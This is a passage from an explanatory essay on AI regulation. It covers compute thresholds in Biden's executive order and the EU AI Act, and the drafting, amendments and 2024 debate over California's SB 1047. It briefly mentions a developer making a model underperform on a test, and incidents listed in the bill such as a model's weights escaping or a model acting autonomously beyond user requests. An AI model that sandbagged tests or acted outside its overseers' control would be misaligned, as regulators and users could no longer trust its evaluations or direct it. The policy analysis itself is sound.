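| Main duties | Report on training, security and test results | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| Who can change the threshold | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, by delegated act |

The costs in the table are based on a low rental price and cover only the final training run. The Commission estimates that training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations costs tens of millions of euros.

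Heim and Koessler think that stricter duties should generally come with a higher threshold. The EU, however, set a lower threshold than the United States and attached heavier duties to it. Developers can contest the classification of their models, which softens the EU rules a little, and Heim and Koessler hoped that the code of practice would make the required precautions depend on test results.

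Critics called the figures arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if it took a model of size 10^26 to "cure cancer". Biden's order would have required the developer of such a model to file reports about it, but would still have allowed its release. His objection is stronger against laws that attach burdensome duties to the same number.

### The forecast inside the number

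A threshold above every existing model takes effect only when developers reach it, so anyone who chooses one is making a forecast, whether or not they write it down. The calculation needs the size of the largest run so far and the rate at which such runs grow:

years until the threshold = log(threshold ÷ largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The largest training run had to grow fivefold from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 to reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues estimated that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The table counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023, first using the middle of that range and then a slower growth rate.

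| Growth in the largest runs | Time to grow fivefold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 13 months | April 2024 |
| 3 times a year | 18 months | September 2024 |
| 2 times a year | 28 months | July 2025 |
| Doubling every two years, as before 2010 | 56 months | November 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, training compute would reach the threshold in 18 months if GPT-4 used 10^25 operations, or in seven months if it used 4 × 10^25.

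At any growth rate close to the recent trend, 10^26 was a threshold for the next generation of models, one or two years away. Biden signed the order more than seven months after GPT-4's release, so on the fastest path in the table companies had less than half a year before the first model crossed it. But as of September 2024 no publicly available model had exceeded 10^26, according to ABC News. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that two had done so by April 2025. Part of the delay may reflect the timing of releases, since a developer carries out a record-breaking run only occasionally and then spends months testing the model before releasing it. The order would have required a report well before release.

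GPT-4 was already above the EU threshold when the threshold was chosen. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, it would by then have reached about 7 × 10^26 operations, some seventy times the threshold. A threshold chosen to pick out the best one or two models of 2023 would therefore cover many more by the time it had legal effect.

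*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 in April 2025, and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median forecast is 81. If the threshold instead moved with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change.

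### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter and do not claim that it measures danger. The California report later made the same recommendation. The American Environmental Protection Agency screens pollution in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does.

The main argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate compute in advance, so a regulator can require strong security before there are any weights to steal.

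Outsiders can also check the figure without learning anything about the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups without a separate test of company size.

Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer might make a model do badly on one test while leaving its other abilities intact. But if the developer cuts training compute and changes nothing else, the model is weaker and probably less dangerous.

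Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only loosely linked to risk. Compute is an inexact guide to a model's prediction errors, as those errors are to its abilities and its abilities are to risk. On some tasks, for example, larger models did worse than smaller ones until developers scaled them up further. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it mainly to trigger notification, testing and risk assessment. A developer might also have to take a few precautions, such as guarding the weights, but could drop them if the tests turned out well.

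It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but falling chip prices are a reason to raise it because they bring smaller developers under the rules. Any evidence that the models it covers are harmless would be another reason to raise it.

Techniques applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, also complicate compute thresholds, because they can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future techniques. They did not expect these techniques to let small models overtake much larger ones, since developers can apply them to large models too.

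In a July 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misrepresented the purpose of thresholds in existing rules, which is mostly to decide who must report and test. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objects that even small models trained on small datasets can set a new standard of capability. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that policymakers had adopted the metric in "good faith" but that it was already becoming obsolete.

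How serious these objections are depends on what a threshold is for. If a government wants early warning of what the most advanced models can do, algorithmic progress does limited damage to a threshold's usefulness, because the leading companies use the same better algorithms in their largest training runs. If it wants to cover every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, a fixed threshold becomes less reliable each year, as smaller runs achieve what once required the largest ones. Erben and colleagues point out that regulators need to decide which aim they have. The EU can deal with some small but dangerous models by designating them individually. Under Biden's order, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to rewrite the technical conditions to cover them.

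## What California's SB 1047 would have required, 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, just over three months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The bill kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but went beyond its reporting duties. Developers would have had to take precautions before training and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office in 2023, had outlined a similar law that would have required developers to test their most advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found.

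The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model would have qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, not counting salaries or data. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training.

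Under the bill, a firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a compute cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The bill called most other copies and modified versions "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking precautions against harm they might cause.

Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both compute limits every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

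The cost condition excluded some models that passed the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's figure of 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations, a developer could exceed the compute threshold by 40% and still fall outside the bill. If cloud prices followed Epoch AI's estimate for chips, 100 million dollars would buy about three times as much compute by 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis of the bill for a June hearing, that the legislature might have to pass another law to lower the cost condition if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

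### The clause on similar performance

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no cost condition. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks, however little compute its developer had used. A model with similar general capability would still be covered if it scored lower on one benchmark.

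By March, Wiener had tied the comparison to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the clause was meant to keep dangerous models under the bill as training became more efficient. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the 2024 model with about 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 10^25 in 2026, and the clause would have covered both models.

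A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed it was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The clause was also hard to apply in time, because the bill's duties began before training, when a developer could only predict a model's scores.

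By 5 June the clause had gone and the bill had its 100-million-dollar condition. A developer could now tell from its computing budget whether the bill applied. But a model as capable as any covered model would have been exempt if its training compute cost less than 100 million dollars. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost condition would still have excluded such a model. The February text would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved, whereas the final text would have exempted larger and larger ones as computing became cheaper.

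### Duties before training

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before it began to train a covered model. The protocol was an early form of the safety framework that later state laws require. It would have had to set out the developer's precautions and tests, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including fine-tuning and access to new tools, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying out the protocol, and the developer would have had to review it every year.

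The company would publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could remove trade secrets, confidential information and details that might endanger the public, but the Attorney General could ask for the full version.

The bill also required the developer to have cybersecurity suited to the model's risks, including defences against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the model's training and every copy under the developer's control. Before doing so, it had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

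Under the February version, a shutdown covered all copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession", including those on rented computers. Developers of open models feared they would have to build an off switch into software that anyone could download. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. The Assembly committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into its hardware without changing the model.

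### Duties before use or release

The bill would have required developers to assess, after training a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and make harmful actions traceable to the model as far as was reasonable. These duties would have applied before any use other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company's engineers could not have used an unreleased model to write software until the company had completed the assessment.

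The developer could not release the model or use it for those other purposes if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer judged this risk itself, without needing a licence, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court.

The final text listed these critical harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
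- mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The February version had a broader exclusion, for any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this might exempt a stabbing spree by a robot, since its creator could have used a knife instead.

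Most of these duties would have required developers to take reasonable care. California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so courts knew how to apply such a standard. They would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive, so a developer that followed the industry's usual practice could still have lost if that practice was careless.

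### Audits, reports and enforcement

From January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had met its duties. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and listed any breaches, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. The agency would not have had to issue its first rules for auditors until January 2027, so the first year's audits could have taken place without them.

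The bill would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The first would have been due within 30 days of a model's first release or use outside training and testing. Each statement would have had to cover the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's protocol would not prevent them.

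The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

The bill would have protected employees who reported an AI model to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection applied even if the model was not a covered model and the employer had broken no law. It also extended to contractors and some unpaid advisers. Companies would have needed an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and would have had to send monthly updates to anyone who raised one.

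The bill would also have applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

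The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a later violation. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a company to change its conduct. Cluster operators would have faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000. The bill would have barred developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers.

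### How the bill changed

The original bill exempted a developer from most of the duties if, before training a model, it made a "positive safety determination" that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer could not test a model until it had trained it. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model if it took the required precautions. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, because it saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above the threshold as risky.

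Another large set of amendments followed in August. Anthropic (2024) had asked for changes in July, in a letter that offered support if legislators amended the bill, and they adopted some of its suggestions. The main differences between the first and final versions were:

| | Introduced, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Above 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars of compute |
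| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance that following it would prevent critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Exemption before training | Positive safety determination | None |
| Training despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No express ban, but use and release prohibited |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
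| False safety certification | Perjury, a crime | No perjury penalty |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Penalties for developers | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Prices for models and clusters | Public and uniform | No rule |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care would have mattered most after an accident. Under reasonable assurance, a court would have asked whether the protocol gave sufficient grounds to expect no critical harm. Under reasonable care, a developer could have argued that it had taken sensible precautions and that the harm had occurred anyway.

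The final bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. The February version allowed penalties for any violation, but let a court issue an injunction or order a model's deletion only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for penalties, but did not repeat that condition for injunctions. The Attorney General could therefore have asked a court to make a developer write a missing protocol before anyone was hurt, but could not have fined the developer for the omission alone.

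### A worked case

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $150 million. Both figures exceed the bill's limits, so the model is covered. Before training, the developer secures its systems, prepares for a shutdown and publishes its protocol. It assesses the finished model, decides the remaining risk is reasonable and releases the weights. Within 30 days, it sends its first statement to the Attorney General.

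A second firm downloads the model and fine-tunes it, paying the same price per operation. Who is responsible for the new version depends on how much compute the second firm uses:

| Compute for fine-tuning | Cost | Status of the new version | Who owes the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 operations | 30 million dollars | New covered model | Second firm |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | 15 million dollars | Covered model derivative | First developer |
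| 10^24 operations | 750,000 dollars | Fits neither definition | Unclear |

Suppose the second firm spent $15 million, and criminals used its version to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The Attorney General could sue the first developer for failing to take reasonable care against dangerous derivatives. If the court agreed, the penalty could reach $15 million for a first violation, and the developer might also have to pay damages. If the second firm had spent $30 million, it would have to meet the bill's requirements for its own model. The first developer would still have some responsibility, because its protocol had to address the risk of someone using its model to create another dangerous covered model.

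The row for 750,000 dollars shows what looks like a drafting mistake. In the June version, any copy with less than the threshold amount of fine-tuning was a derivative. The final text added the 10-million-dollar condition to the definition of a new covered model, which protected small firms, but also added it to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than 10 million dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless someone had also combined it with other software. A court might have filled the gap, since the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

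Small-scale fine-tuning was also the most likely way to make a safe model dangerous. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked figure. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below the fine-tuning limit. The bill's reasonable care standard did not require such a guarantee, but the limit stayed at 3 × 10^25 operations.

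### The models Wiener expected

Senator Scott Wiener said he was writing the bill for future models. When he introduced it, his office described the covered systems as "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today" in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*. At the June hearing he said such models "do not exist today, but will exist in the near future", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The bill's findings included a warning that "future development in artificial intelligence" could help to create weapons of mass destruction, and legislators kept that wording from February to August.

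The Assembly committee estimated that a model would need roughly ten times as much compute as any existing one to be covered. At the growth rate of the time, developers would reach that level in about a year and a half. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that tests of current models had found "warning signs" but no hazardous capabilities. Like Anderljung and colleagues, he argued that the next generation might be different, but he did not predict that the first model above the threshold would be dangerous. That uncertainty is a more direct argument for requiring tests than for imposing the heavier duties.

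Some parts of the bill would have been useful even if AI had stopped improving. Whistleblower protection and customer records are examples. Others are hard to explain unless legislators expected dangerous models within a few years:

- Developers had to be able to stop a training run, which matters for safety only if a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it.
- The protocol had to consider whether a model could help to modify itself or create another covered model.
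- The February version told the Frontier Model Division to set up a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI.
- The agency had to revise the compute limits every year, a pace that suits a technology that changes greatly between one legislative session and the next.

At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. He replied that legislators had acted on data privacy and social media only after the damage was done.

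## The dispute over whether SB 1047 came too early, 2024

Companies, researchers and politicians fought over SB 1047 throughout the summer of 2024, in open letters, newspaper essays and lobbying campaigns. Few people on either side thought that existing models could cause the catastrophes the bill described. The two sides disagreed about how soon later models might, and whether rules written before then would help. Some opponents also had objections that didn't depend on how near the danger was.

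### The case for acting before the danger arrives

On 7 August 2024, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, wrote to California's leaders together with the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that, without precautions, some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They called SB 1047 the bare minimum, since it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks.

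Some investors had dismissed these risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This answers complaints about liability, because a company that causes no catastrophe pays no damages, but not complaints about audits, protocols and record-keeping, which cost money whether or not the danger is real.

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also thought companies could feasibly test models for such abilities. Some worked for companies that opposed the bill, so they had little to gain by signing the statement.

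In a letter of 11 August, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener (2024) quoted an expert who had tested an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". This one tester's impression suggests rapid improvement but does not show when a model would become dangerous.

### Anthropic's two letters

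Anthropic expected danger soon but thought it was too early for detailed rules. In its July letter, Anthropic wrote that methods for preventing catastrophes still required original research. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. If the state prescribed precautions so early, it might choose the wrong ones and lock the industry into them.

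The company proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Developers who doubted a risk could then choose not to guard against it, but would face liability if they were wrong.

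Legislators adopted many of these changes in August but rejected others. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years. Anthropic still objected to the state's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a state agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors.

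Amodei described a dilemma that explains much of the disagreement among experts. Fast progress makes regulation urgent, but it also means that nobody yet knows the best precautions. He proposed a law that would require a safety process without prescribing its contents, followed perhaps two or three years later by more detailed rules. Much of the public debate failed to separate the question of how soon models will become dangerous from the question of how soon anyone can write good rules for them.

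### Opponents who thought the danger remote or unproven

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but thought they were wrong about the pace of progress. VentureBeat reported that he responded to the employees' statement by saying many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naïveté about the difficulty of the next steps, and exaggerated faith in their employers' lead. These might explain the views of some young engineers, but Hinton had decades of experience and had left Google the year before. LeCun also gave no date or test that could later have shown who was right.

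Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and runs an AI investment fund, called the harms hypothetical in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He wanted California to pay for research into unidentified harms before passing a law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that the bill would bring almost no benefit, because federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker but do not require a developer to find out whether its model would help one.

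Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a more careful argument in a letter published by the committee (2024). She supported AI regulation in principle but wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". No standard test could reliably show developers whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the bill relied on guidance that federal agencies had not yet issued. Lofgren also saw ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, but little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) also called the requirements "premature".

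Wiener answered Lofgren point by point. To the charge that SB 1047 neglected present harms, he gave a good answer, pointing out that the California legislature considers bills one at a time and that about 30 other AI bills were still pending, including several on deepfakes and one on discrimination. He also pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published detailed draft guidance in July, and that the bill could keep up with new standards because it referred to them instead of fixing its own. This was only a partial answer, because a developer could follow the draft guidance and still not know whether its tests had missed something.

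Wiener answered the charge that the bill was premature by saying that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. Lofgren had asked for further study, not complete clarity, but she had not said how much evidence would be enough, so a legislator could make the same objection every year until a disaster occurred. But her doubts about testing did not make every kind of rule premature. They were a stronger objection to holding a developer liable on the basis of immature tests than to making it publish the tests it had run.

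Critics had attacked the bill in an earlier letter for adopting the precautionary principle, the idea that whoever proposes a risky activity must first show that it is safe. In June a coalition objected, in a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. But the bill required that guarantee only for its early exemption, not for training, and legislators removed the exemption that month.

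### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

A simple model shows how the verdict depends on the timing. Suppose a legislature can pass a law now or wait until dangerous models appear. The comparison uses five quantities:

- *W* is the number of years the legislature is considering.
- *p* is the probability that dangerous models appear within that time.
- *c* is what the law costs each year, in compliance and lost innovation.
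- *d* is the delay, in years, between the appearance of dangerous models and the start of a new law.
- *h* is the expected harm that the law would prevent each year once such models exist.

Acting now costs *c* × *W*. Waiting leaves the public unprotected for *d* years if the danger arrives, so its expected cost is *p* × *d* × *h*. Acting now is better if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c* × *W*

Take some invented numbers. The law costs 100 million dollars a year, so five years of it cost 500 million. Once dangerous models exist, there is a 4% chance each year of a disaster costing 50 billion dollars, and the law would halve that chance. It would then prevent an expected 1 billion dollars of harm a year. The table gives the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars:

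| Chance of dangerous models within five years | Delay of six months | Delay of two years | Delay of four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| 25% | 125 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 250 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If the legislature can act within six months, it should wait even when the chance of danger is 50%. If legislating takes two years, acting now and waiting are equally good at a 25% chance, and if it takes four years, they are equally good at 12.5%. Someone who thinks the danger will probably not arrive within five years can therefore still support a law now, if the law imposes little burden and legislation is slow.

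Most of the arguments about SB 1047 concerned one of these quantities. LeCun thought *p* was small. Critics who expected the bill to devastate start-ups thought *c* was large. If the law cost $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, waiting would be better in every cell of the table. Lofgren argued that the science was immature, which implies a lower *h*, because rules based on poor tests prevent less harm. If the law were half as effective, the break-even probability at a two-year delay would rise from 25% to 50%. As for *d*, Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and the first mandatory audits would not have begun until 2026.

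The model favours waiting by assuming that the legislature notices a dangerous AI system at once, and by counting the burden of early action for the full five years even if the danger arrives in the first. But it also favours acting early, because it assumes that a law passed today is as good as one passed later with better knowledge.

Bengio pointed out in an essay of 15 August that a legislature can repeal a bad law, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. But Anthropic warned that a burdensome or illogical first law could discredit efforts to prevent catastrophic risks in general, so an early mistake could also be hard to undo.

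### Regulating models or their uses

Some critics would have opposed SB 1047 even if dangerous models had been a year away. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so Ng wanted legislators to regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology industry association, similarly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about the AI Act a year earlier.

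Anthropic had already answered a version of Ng's argument in July. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts should not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, a means of prevention that motor and laptop manufacturers lack. The final bill also required reasonable care, not the guarantee that Ng thought impossible. The reply succeeds for weapons and cyberattacks, where users do not intend to obey rules about use. Ng's argument is stronger for medical devices and product reviews, but SB 1047 did not regulate those.

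### Open models and the "kill switch"

Anyone can download an open model, modify it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, expected the bill to devastate this practice. In an essay for *Fortune*, Li (2024) wrote that every model over the threshold would need a "kill switch" that let its developer shut it down at any time. She argued that programmers would not build on such a model and that students would lose access to models they needed to study. LeCun said that without open models "AI start-ups will just die", according to The Nation (2024).

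The claim about the kill switch was mostly wrong by the time Li made it. In June, legislators had already amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered modified versions of a model only if the developer controlled them. But a16z found a gap in the amended text, which did not apply this limit to the original model. Wiener said the bill was never meant to cover models that had left the developer's possession, and the final text closed the gap.

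Liability was a more serious problem for open models. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care against harm from most modified versions, and the developer of an open model cannot watch what others do with it. Lofgren thought developers would respond by no longer releasing such models. Small companies would then lose access to advanced models they could never afford to train. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

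In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) did not deny that the bill would make some releases harder. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model was already public. For open models much more advanced than those of 2024, he thought compliance should involve more than a line in the terms of service, and that a democratic process should weigh the risks against the benefits. This argument defends making some releases harder but does not refute the objection. How convincing it is depends on how dangerous the next open models would be, so this part of the dispute was also about timing.

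SB 1047 would have had little immediate effect, because even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, was well below the bill's compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener also cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a concession to open-source developers.

### Whether Congress should do it

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and most experts on them work for federal agencies. It said that if states competed for these few experts, every agency would have less expertise. OpenAI also feared a patchwork of state laws, and listed bills in Congress that it supported. Eight members of Congress had already asked Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it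 "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). After the August amendments, members of Congress wrote in another letter, published by the House Science Committee (2024), that the bill had improved but its basic design still had substantial problems.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because although OpenAI's letter objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, it did not call any of the developers' duties unreasonable.

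Wiener, Bengio and Anthropic agreed that federal rules could be better in principle, but doubted that Congress would pass any in time. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Anthropic suggested that California could use federal guidance on national security in its own rules, which would ease the shortage of experts. The case for leaving the matter to Congress also depends on whether Congress is likely to act before dangerous models arrive. The worry about a patchwork of state laws is different, because it would grow with each state that passed one.

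### Start-ups, prison and leaving California

Wiener and a16z argued over how the bill would affect small companies. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener insisted that start-ups were exempt because a covered model had to cost more than 100 million dollars to train. a16z answered in August that many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the limit applied to the compute for a single model, not a company's total funding. Bengio and colleagues were more accurate than Wiener in saying the cost was out of reach for "all but the largest startups".

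a16z made three further claims about coverage:

- Fine-tuning could bring a company under the law whatever it cost. This was correct on 2 August, but legislators then added the 10-million-dollar condition.
- Anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This was wrong, because the original developer kept the duties for most modified versions.
- At least three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. This was misleading, because that limit applied to fine-tuning. For original training it was 10^26, which no public model had reached.

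The most alarming claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". It came from a letter organised by Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, as reported in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener rightly called the claim false. The bill at the time required developers to certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury, but perjury means deliberately making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it.

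a16z had a better version of the complaint. Company officers would have to describe uncertain risks under oath, and their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August, which settled the question of prison but not of overcautious paperwork.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave the state. Wiener replied that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. a16z objected in a letter that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. In the same letter, a16z argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company could escape the law by moving to Texas. A court would have had to decide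 whether the law applied to developers outside California.

Lofgren also worried that a company could stay where it was but not release its best models in California, and Wiener's reply didn't address this. Meta had just decided to withhold an advanced model from the EU, citing the regulations there.

### What the polls asked

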